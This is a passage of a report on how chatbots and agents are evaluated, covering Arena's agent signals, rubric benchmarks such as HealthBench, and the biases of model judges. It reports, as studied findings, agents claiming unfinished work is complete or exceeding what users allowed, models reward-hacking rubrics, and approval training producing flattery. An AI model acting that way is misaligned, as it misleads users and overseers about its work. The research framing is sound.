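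Vague feedback also helped. In a smaller test with damaged replies, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of these replies they fixed by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should have preferred it. For damaged replies, the judge, a stronger Gemini model, chose that revision 55% of the time when Gemini had written the revisions and 81% when Qwen had. For real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%. If such errors are common, the reward model's preference in the earlier study is weak evidence of whether feedback helps.

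The results from the damaged replies are more reliable than those from real conversations. For the damaged replies, people who checked whether the problems had been fixed agreed well with the automatic check, with a kappa of 0.81. In real conversations kappa was only 0.24, so those percentages could be quite inaccurate. The test is also somewhat circular, because a model that has read a complaint will naturally do better when the score depends on answering that complaint. The experiment shows that the messages contain usable information, but not that the users would have been happy with the revisions.

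Before the test on real conversations, the researchers had a model remove feedback that applied only to one person, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the cases, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 decisions. The filter makes sense for training a model that serves everyone. But an evaluator looking for implicit objectives would want many of the removed messages, because "make it vegan" is what the user had left out of the prompt.

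Some of these messages can also help test other models. "We don't have a car" describes the traveller, so an evaluator can add it to the original prompt and give both to any model, but the complaint that day four repeats day one applies only to a plan with that fault. Other messages are only partly reusable. A couple who call Zermatt too expensive reveal something about their budget, but they might have accepted the same price for a place they liked more.

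### How Arena ranks agents without votes

Comparing two replies side by side is less practical when a model spends an hour building a website. Arena's *Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a ranking that uses no pairwise votes. A person works with one agent, and Arena judges the model from what happens in the session. Arena revised the signals and their definitions on 18 November 2026, but until then it used these five:

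| Signal | What counts in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last button press on a task is an approval |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaints |
| Steerability | After a correction, the user accepts the model's next attempt |
| Bash recovery | After a faulty command, the model needs few tries to get one to work |
| Tool hallucination | The model doesn't call tools that don't exist |

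Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so every model should get a similar mix of people and tasks. If users of one model complain less, the likely reason is the model. For each signal, Arena calculates how many percentage points a model is above or below the average model. The overall score is the plain average of the five results, according to Arena's *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* (2026). On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) had 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models, and Claude Opus 5 scored 12.19 points above average.

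Three of the five signals depend on the user's reaction, while the other two, bash recovery and tool hallucination, measure technical skill. With equal weights, these two make up 40% of the score, so a model could gain five points overall by improving 12.5 points on each, even if its users were no more satisfied. The three signals based on user reactions therefore show better than the overall score whether people got what they asked for.

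Random assignment doesn't remove every bias, because some signals cover only part of the sessions. The steerability rate includes only tasks in which the user corrected the model. Suppose model A fails at first on ten hard tasks and fixes five of them after a correction, or 50%. Model B fails at first on the same ten and on ten easy ones, then fixes five of the hard tasks and all the easy ones, or 75%. B looks easier to steer only because it also failed the easy tasks. Approvals and praise have a related problem, since users who press a button or write "looks great" may differ from those who say nothing.

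The sessions also show that people's instructions develop as they work. Arena found that users hand over a whole job in most opening messages, but after the first response they take back control far more often than they give up more of it.

Users can only react to what they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present a partly finished job as complete, and a user who believes them may press the approval button. In October 2026 Arena therefore published a separate index of 27 models, based on 90,000 agent sessions. It measures how often models claim to have finished when they haven't, go beyond what the user asked or allowed, or attribute something to the user that the evidence contradicts.

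## Can written criteria score an open-ended prompt?

Arena had to decide which faults to count before it could build its index of agents' false claims. An evaluator can do the same for a single prompt by writing a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, and marking each reply on each criterion. The rubric replaces the loose question "Which itinerary is better?" with several narrower ones, such as whether the plan includes a boat trip, that most people would answer the same way.

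### A rubric for the Swiss itinerary

Suppose an evaluator has two plans to score. Reply A is a rail tour with a boat trip at Lucerne, a mountain hike and a different hotel every night. It gives no costs and wrongly calls the Jungfraujoch the highest point in Switzerland. Reply B is a series of day trips by train from two hotels, mostly to museums and old towns, with an estimated cost for each day.

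| Item | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans five different days | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Includes at least two outdoor activities | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Estimates the cost | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses no more than two hotels | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contains a factual error | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 available | 10 (67%) | 9 (60%) |

Reply A wins. But if the evaluator raises the hotel item from 2 points to 5 to suit a family with a small child, the maximum score becomes 18. A still has 10 points (56%), but B now has 12 (67%) and wins, although neither reply has changed. If the evaluator hadn't thought to include the hotel item, A would have won by 10 points to 7.

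Unlike an Arena voter, whose objective is unstated, the evaluator here has written the objective down as a choice of items and weights. Anyone can dispute it, or change it and mark the same replies again. But the prompt doesn't mention hotels, so the evaluator still had to decide how much they matter.

The weight determines which plan ranks higher here because the two plans are close and have different strengths. In practice, the choice of rubric items may matter more than their weights. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a paper on the search service Yuanbao, compared a model's rubric scores with human judgments on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets. The two agreed on 79.3% of pairs with the full rubric and 79.0% when every item had the same weight. Agreement fell to 72.8% without the negative items, such as the one for factual errors above.

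### From general scales to checklists

Early rubrics used the same items for every prompt. In HELM Instruct (Zhang et al., February 2024), people and language models rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Many models scored close to perfect for understandability but had more room to improve in helpfulness and conciseness.

The raters were two groups of crowdworkers and two models, and the correlation between any two of the four ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. They disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The disagreement about conciseness is unsurprising, because whether a reply is too long depends on how much the user wanted to read, and raters using a general scale have to guess that.

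*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has a separate checklist for each of its 1,024 real user prompts. Two language models drafted five to ten questions per prompt, and people reviewed them. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with data, a discussion of young people and references to ancient Indian history. The paper prints six checklist questions for this prompt. Five restate the user's requests, and the sixth is whether the essay has a clear structure.

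This works well for a detailed prompt, but "Explain inflation" contains almost nothing to restate, so whoever writes the checklist has to invent most of the criteria. In WildBench, the model judge also reads the checklist and then gives an overall score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up the answers, so readers can't see how much weight each item received.

### How HealthBench scores a conversation

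OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation. Its rubrics are the work of 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), this took 11 months. A language model reads each reply and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. The score for a conversation is:

score = points for all the criteria that the reply meets / total of the positive points

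Negative criteria describe faults, so meeting one costs points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of needles. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, and she asks what she should know. The rubric has six items:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients take insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
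| Responds to the fear of needles | 6 |
| Advises asking a healthcare provider about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

A reply that does the first four things and avoids the two faults gets 22 of 22 points. One that ignores her fear gets 16, or 73%. If it also invents a clinical fact, it drops to 8 points, or 36%. A reply that has both faults and does nothing right scores −45%. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single conversations, but a model's average can't go below zero.

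Someone still has to decide whether a reply meets a criterion such as "responds to the fear of needles", and physicians often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a given reply met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The physicians judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. They actually agreed on about 78%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38. This is no higher than the agreement on general helpfulness in HelpSteer2, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Written criteria can produce much better agreement, as the stated rules in *EUDAIMONIA* did.

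OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria, so a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both in the range of 55–75%. These percentages are probably F1 scores too, since plain agreement among physicians was higher. The model is therefore about as reliable as another physician, which is a modest standard.

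Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The wording and subject of the criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. When a prompt left out context or was ambiguous, the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as for prompts without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A rubric doesn't fully solve the problem of underspecified prompts, because a physician judging whether advice suits a patient must still imagine the patient. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

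Model graders can be much more consistent with one another. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two model families used a rubric to mark the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed by an average of 0.021 within a family and 0.039 between families. The judges didn't favour longer answers or those from their own family. This consistency makes a rubric score repeatable, even if the rubric contains the wrong items.

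### Scores in 2026

HealthBench has a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and about a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, built a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 equally weighted criteria for each. On all three tests, the best models scored higher than doctors:

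| Test | Highest model score | Physicians' own replies |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | 60% (OpenAI's o3) | 13% |
| HealthBench Professional (April 2026) | 59.0 (GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians) | 43.7 |
| ClinConsensus (2026) | 52.1% (best of 11 models) | 34.0% |

The ordinary version of GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. These scores predate the models that led Arena in the autumn, and OpenAI built the test, which included its own model.

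The doctors' low marks are partly a result of the scoring method. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, and a doctor who answers in three sentences will miss many of them. In ClinConsensus, physicians' replies met about ten of the 30 criteria that other physicians had written. Either doctors leave out much that patients need, or the rubrics list more than any one patient needs. Doctors came much closer to the models on HealthBench Professional, where they had unlimited time and internet access. That benchmark's standard score also adjusts for length, according to the reference site LLM Reference.

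Zheng and colleagues used the doctors' average to set a minimum standard. In their main score, a reply that meets nine or fewer of the 30 criteria scores zero, and each additional criterion adds 1/21. Meeting 15 criteria is therefore worth 29% instead of 50%. The 11 models scored between 17.8% and 32.9% on this measure. These scores also depend on how the researchers chose the cases, since they had removed those on which three earlier models did well.

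Scores from different versions of the same test can be far apart. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 88 on 500 HealthBench items. In Inspect Evals' run, GPT-5.1 scored about 50 on 250 conversations. A single model update is unlikely to explain a gap of about 38 points, so the two tests probably used different items or graded them differently. The same model, o3, scored 60% in OpenAI's run and 50.5% in Inspect Evals' run, which used a different grader and a smaller sample.

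The study with the score of 88 also suggests that rubrics can detect large differences between models, at least in medicine. Three general models beat two specialised clinical tools by at least 14 points on HealthBench, and 12 clinicians also put those three ahead when they reviewed replies to 100 other questions without knowing which model wrote them. Rubric tests in law and finance are also growing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one with 15,656 criteria for 928 financial research tasks.

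### Criteria that people discover while reading

People who write rubrics often discover what they want only while reading replies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*

In one study, nine professionals who build products with language models wrote automatic checks for a model that picked out up to three well-known people, places or organisations from a tweet. They could mark the model's replies as good or bad and edit their criteria.

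Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad reply, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had a rule that every item the model picked out must be a proper noun, but after reading more replies they wanted to require only that most were. One participant said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another marked a reply as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

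The study is small and covers one task. But that task was far more precise than a request for a holiday plan, so drift is probably at least as common with open-ended prompts.

One remedy is to read replies before finishing the rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the language model that writes the criteria a set of replies along with the prompt. This helps with faults in those replies, but later models may have new ones. If they do, the evaluator has to revise the rubric and rescore the stored replies, which is still easier than correcting votes.

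### Whose aim do the items express?

A keen hiker writing the Swiss rubric might give outdoor activities 6 points, even if the traveller who wrote the prompt wants to see museums. The rubric would then measure how well a reply suits the hiker. *GAPS* (2025) makes a similar objection to HealthBench, which chooses and weights criteria without explaining why one matters more than another.

For medical facts, there is an outside standard to check against. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. The researchers used a language model for most of this work and checked its results by hand:

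| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports no consensus or too little evidence | 9 |
| Not a clinical matter | 150 |

Guidelines support about 89% of the clinical criteria, and so only a few are one doctor's personal opinion. The other 150 criteria cover things like formatting and asking for context, where the right answer depends more on the user and no guideline can settle it. Guideline support also doesn't show that a criterion deserves 7 points instead of 3.

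Letting a prompt's author write the rubric suits people who already know what good work looks like in their own field. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test with professional tasks, takes a similar approach. A language model drafts the criteria, then the expert who contributed the prompt, or another expert, rewrites and weights them. This wouldn't work for someone who typed "Explain inflation" because they don't understand inflation.

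Other people's criteria can still be useful if enough users share them. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice users' unstated needs, a model wrote some replies after reading a rubric and others without one. Raters preferred the replies written with the rubric in 79.9% of 144 comparisons. But the raters hadn't written the prompts, so the result shows only that the rubrics matched other outsiders' guesses about what users wanted.

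### Training a model to meet the items

Developers also use rubrics to train models, which then learn to do whatever earns points. A model trained on the Swiss rubric would learn to include a hike in every plan, even for a traveller who uses a wheelchair.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of effect in medical consultations. After training on rubric scores, the models' coverage of the rubric's items rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of their replies fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two model judges then compared pairs of replies without a rubric. One preferred the model without rubric training in about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other did in nearly all of them.

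Poor grading is part of the problem, because a model can learn to get credit for rubric items it hasn't met. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stricter grader reduced the damage without eliminating it. Trained models still won on the rubric but lost in an overall comparison, since qualities missing from the rubric, such as relevance and conciseness, could get worse without lowering the score. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that even qualities on the rubric can decline. If most items concern completeness and only one concerns clarity, a model can raise its total score by making its answers more complete but less clear.

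Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Xia and colleagues compare replies separately on each quality, so that a quality with many items doesn't dominate.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn a fixed list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for and repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

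The evidence of harm comes largely from model judges, so it is less certain that people would also prefer the untrained models. But appropriateness fell sharply, and the same thing happened with votes, where training on approval made GPT-4o flatter its users. A developer who trains on one rubric should therefore test the model another way, such as with votes from people who haven't seen the rubric.

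### Good replies that nobody foresaw

A model might answer the Basel prompt by asking who is travelling and how much they can spend. This reply scores 0 out of 15 on the Swiss rubric, although it may be what the couple with a small child need. By contrast, 594 of HealthBench's conversations, about 12%, test whether the model notices that information is missing and asks for it.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gives rubric writers rules meant to prevent gaps. Each item should test one condition, no two items should penalise the same error, and any reply that meets every positive item and has none of the listed faults must be very good. The last rule keeps bad replies from scoring well, but a good reply may still meet only half the items and score badly. *Rubricon* (2026) addresses this problem more directly. When its rubric-writing model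 receives an expert's answer as an example, the instructions warn that other good answers should still pass.

More good replies satisfy a broader criterion. For example, a travel plan that keeps spending down with a rail pass and free museums but gives no total would fail "Estimates the cost" and pass "Helps the traveller control spending". But a broader criterion also requires more judgement from the grader. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that call for a value judgement than about factual ones.

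### Do rubrics and votes pick the same winner?

In the Yuanbao study, the model's preferred set of search results differed from the human choice in 20.7% of pairs when it scored with a rubric, and in 31.3% without one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested longer texts, using rubrics from a model trained on experts' preferences between research reports. Scores from these rubrics differed from the experts' choice in 34.3% of pairs, but two experts also disagreed in 28.6%. Much of the difference between rubric scores and human choices may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

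*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful comparison of rubric scores and pairwise votes, with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote replies at three levels of quality, following instructions that asked for excellent, good or intermediate performance on qualities such as depth, precision and judgement. For each task, a lawyer either scored three replies with a rubric written by legal experts or voted on the three possible pairs.

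| | Votes | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the reply meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation for votes is so high because it pools about 17 votes on each pair of levels, which cancels much of the noise in single votes. Pooling the rubric scores helped far less. In about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, replies from different levels got the same points, so most items didn't separate excellent from intermediate work. Experienced lawyers may recognise persuasive or strategic writing that is hard to describe in a list of criteria.

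But the better replies were usually longer, and voters prefer longer replies. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which reply was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the votes' advantage over guessing. Without the effect of length, voters would have favoured the intended reply roughly 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. This adjustment may be too large, because length may be part of the quality in legal work, where a thorough answer has to cover unusual cases. The intended order is also only an assumption about which replies were better, and a different rubric might have matched it more closely.

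No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so the study can't show how often one person's rubric score would contradict their own vote. When the two conflict, the vote may be wrong. *SurveyLens* (2026), which compares long academic surveys, suggests that titles and headings influenced experts even when they were supposed to judge only the content.

Asking the same person to mark replies against written criteria and to compare them directly would help explain why the two results conflict. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* describes a ranking, retired by January 2025, in which annotators marked each reply on 12 yes-or-no criteria, then compared the two replies on a seven-point scale and explained their rating in writing. If someone prefers the lower-scoring Swiss plan because it leaves the afternoons free, the evaluator has found a criterion missing from the rubric.

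## Can a language model judge in the user's place?

Human judgements are expensive. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $25 an hour for *PRIMEAPE*, a collection of comparisons in seven languages. Each comparison took 12 minutes, partly because annotators had to explain their choices in writing, so it cost about $5. In 2024 a model could judge a comparison for about 2.5 cents.

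Model judges can score replies against a rubric or a description of the user. Often, though, evaluators ask them to choose the better of two replies without any criteria. Arena voters do the same task, but with prompts they wrote themselves.

### How the comparison works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped to make this method standard. It usually has four steps:

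1. The evaluator gives the judge a prompt and two replies, A and B, and asks which is better.
2. The judge answers A, B or tie. Some evaluators also ask how large the difference is.
3. The evaluator swaps the replies and asks again, because many judges favour whichever reply comes first.
4. After repeating this for every prompt, the evaluator turns the verdicts into a win rate against a baseline, one fixed model that every other model has to face.

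With 500 prompts, each judged in both orders, each model gets 1,000 verdicts. If a model wins 520, ties 160 and loses 320, and each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 60%.

If a judge picks the first reply both before and after the replies swap places, it has chosen each model once, which has the same effect as a tie. A tie can therefore mean that the replies are equally good or that the judge's two choices conflicted.

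### From live prompts back to a fixed set

Arena-Hard, which Arena's organisers, LMSYS, released in April 2024, applies this method to Arena prompts. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* explains how LMSYS reduced 200,000 prompts to 500. Software first grouped the prompts into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then checked each prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it asks for a specific output, needs specialist knowledge or involves solving a problem. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose prompts met at least six criteria on average, and drew two prompts from each.

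The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's reply with the baseline's on a five-step scale. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an older model. A heavy loss counts more than a narrow one. LMSYS fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and converts the resulting scores into win rates.

Anyone can repeat the resulting test on the same prompts for about $25 per model. LMSYS compared it with Arena's ranking of 20 models, using only pairs that Arena's votes could separate with confidence. A test got +1 for confidently ranking a pair in the same order as Arena, −1 for confidently ranking it in the opposite order, and 0 if it couldn't separate the pair with confidence. Arena-Hard averaged 0.89 and MT-Bench only 0.26. Their rank correlations with Arena were almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.91, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that a test can separate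 similar models.

But the selection removes many of the prompts that make conversations hard to score. LMSYS found that low-scoring topics tended to be trivial or ambiguous, and "Explain inflation" would probably meet only one or two of the criteria. Most of the remaining prompts are well-defined technical problems. The agreement with Arena suggests that models that solved such problems were also popular in early 2024, but it doesn't show that the judge can choose between two holiday plans. By autumn 2026, the most capable models were not always the most popular, as GPT-6 Astra's modest place on Arena showed.

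### Same observations, different winners

LMSYS also ran the test with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, and the win rates changed considerably:

| Model | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9% | 30.6% |
| Yi-34B | 23.1% | 46.6% |

All the Claude models scored higher when Claude was the judge, but so did Yi-34B, another company's model, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation. Claude penalised small errors less than GPT-4-Turbo did. In a few cases, the judges also interpreted the user's request differently. For a coding question, Claude might choose the most educational reply, while GPT-4-Turbo chose the most practical one. LMSYS thinks GPT-4-Turbo was closer to the average user, but a student and an engineer could type the same question and want different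 replies.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such differences with 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of replies. Each judge was asked which reply was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. With two severely position-biased judges excluded, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers about insight all found plan A more insightful, so they mainly disagreed about which quality mattered more.

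This doesn't explain every disagreement. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which reply was more accurate.

If the prompt doesn't settle which quality matters most, the judge uses its own priorities unless an evaluator tells it to report the conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this instruction with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 MultiPref pairs where four raters agreed that the replies had conflicting strengths, such as one being more helpful and the other more truthful. The judge could name a winner only if one reply was better on at least one quality and worse on none. It reported a conflict in 29 of 45 valid judgements and named a winner in the other 16. It never broke the rule, so in those 16 judgements it must have assessed the qualities differently from the raters.

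### Why agreement with the majority can mislead

Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with the majority's choice. Suppose people split 60/40 in favour of reply A:

| Judge's behaviour | Agreement with a random person | Agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 60% | 100% |
| Chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 60% |

The first judge looks perfect, although 40% of people disagree with it. The second reproduces the split and looks mediocre.

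The difference also affects win rates. Suppose people prefer model A by 60 to 40 on 70% of prompts, and model B by 60 to 40 on the rest. A wins 54% of human votes, a lead of 28 points on Arena's scale. A judge that always sides with the majority prefers A on 70% of prompts, which gives A a lead of 147 points. Such a judge can also reverse the ranking. If people prefer A by 55 to 45 on 60% of prompts and B by 90 to 10 on the rest, A wins only 37% of human votes but 60% of the judge's verdicts.

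Published comparisons between judges and people can be misleading for the same reason. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the majority in 72% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in only 56%. But matching a majority is easier than matching one person. A rough calculation from the 56% figure shows that one person could match the more popular answer at most about 67% of the time, so the judge's advantage is smaller than it looks. In a fairer test, the researchers replaced one annotator with the judge. In 84.1% of comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the person it replaced had.

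*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared each of four annotators, and then each model judge, with the majority of three annotators. People agreed with the majority 67.0% of the time and the best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, 66.2%, so the judge was about as good as one more annotator. On general questions, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, people agreed with the majority only 59.5% of the time. Always choosing the shorter reply to these questions did better than both people and judges, at 61.6%.

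The majority also depends on whom the evaluator hired. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Three open-weight judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The reason is unknown, but an evaluator who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" can leave unclear which humans are meant.

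*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters for every answer they find reasonable instead of only one. A rater could then mark both "rail tour better" and "car tour better", because each suits some travellers. A tie would not record this, since it could also mean that the two plans suit everyone equally well. In the paper's test of judges that look for toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the paper's method selected.

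### What judges do when people are divided

Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked whether a judge becomes less decisive when people disagree. They used Arena-Hard's judge prompt on pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counted how often the judge named a winner:

| What the annotators did | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
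| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed sharply | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when people found the replies about equally good. But on MultiPref, it picked a winner just as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed, though this may be chance, and the drop disappeared on pairs where people were sharply divided.

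The judge isn't necessarily wrong, since a person who prefers the car tour doesn't call a tie just because someone else might prefer the train. The problem arises when an evaluator treats one judge's verdict as everybody's.

Judges may also penalise models for asking what the user wants. In a separate test with underspecified prompts, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also examined the 50 WildBench prompts that their reward model predicted would be most divisive. A model had asked for clarification in six cases and lost five of them. That is a very small sample, and if each case were a coin toss, the model would lose at least five about one time in nine.

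A low score for a clarifying question is understandable, because the reply contains no itinerary and the judge has no access to the better plan that might follow. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), users who went through the whole conversation felt better understood and were more satisfied when they received clarifying questions. But they also spent less time checking the replies and were more likely to miss mistakes on the points those questions covered, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the final replies were better.

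### Do newer judges behave the same way?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used judges from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated their test exactly with 2026 models. Related tests suggest that newer judges are still too decisive. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that the judges called ties far less often than people did. When the five best judges all contradicted the annotator, they usually picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Each pair had only one annotator, though, so the data can't show where people would have disagreed with each other.

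A decisive judge is useful when one reply is better than the other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 often gave two replies the same score when it rated them separately, even though the reference standard favoured one of them. When it compared such replies directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of pairs and agreed with the standard in 78.5%. Without such a standard, nobody can tell whether the judge's choice is right or only one of two reasonable opinions.

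There is also some contrary evidence. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models had the option of answering "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain when the human annotators disagreed. Such an option may also help when models judge preferences, although interpreting a court opinion is a different task.

Asking judges how confident they are is less promising. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared how relevant two passages were to a search. In about 75% of the cases where they contradicted themselves when the passages were swapped, they reported more than 95% confidence both times. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 matched the overall distribution of people's preferences between pieces of code but often differed from people on individual pairs, so a judge can have a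 realistic rate of disagreement but disagree on the wrong pairs.

### Position, length and family

Judges in PRIMEAPE chose whichever reply came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap, ranging from 31.1% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models aren't always more consistent. Jha's three judges, which include two Qwen3.6 models, reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. When only the output format changed, from a structured record to a single number, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 pairs.

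Swapping the order of the replies doesn't remove a preference for length. In PRIMEAPE, judges chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. In their overall verdicts, judges and people favoured the longer reply about equally often when the lengths were similar, but judges chose it about 9 percentage points more often when one reply was at least twice as long. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that model judges also favoured vague and flattering replies more than people did, so using a judge could make the flattery problem on Arena worse.

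In PRIMEAPE, judges favored replies from their own model family by 5 to 11 points in nine of 12 pairings of judge and related model. The effect was strongest for the most subjective questions, overall quality and naturalness, so narrower questions may reduce it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) used one fixed evaluation prompt to assess how consistent models stayed in long dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 in 94.0% and 91.5% of 200 cases, ranked the models identically and showed no significant family preference.

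### When three verdicts contradict each other

A judge can also produce a preference cycle by itself. Suppose it prefers whichever Swiss itinerary is better on at least two of three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Pace | B | C | A |
| Scenery | C | A | B |

A beats B on cost and scenery, B beats C on cost and pace, and C beats A on pace and scenery. The judge applied the same rule each time, so a more careful judge wouldn't remove the cycle.

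Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A. A test with one baseline hides this contradiction because it never compares the other two chatbots directly. If B is the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C. If A is the baseline, C ranks first. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistent choices in language models, which makes such contradictions plausible, but it is unclear how often they affect chatbot rankings. An evaluator can find out by having the judge compare all three pairs on a sample of prompts.

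### Adding a human answer

Lyu and colleagues also gave judges a reply that a person had written, for comparison. This raised GPT-4's agreement with annotators by 3.2 points, the largest overall gain. The effect on Llama-3.1-70B varied by task:

| Task | Judge alone | With a human answer | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning about numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
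| Writing, such as a poem about tacos | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |

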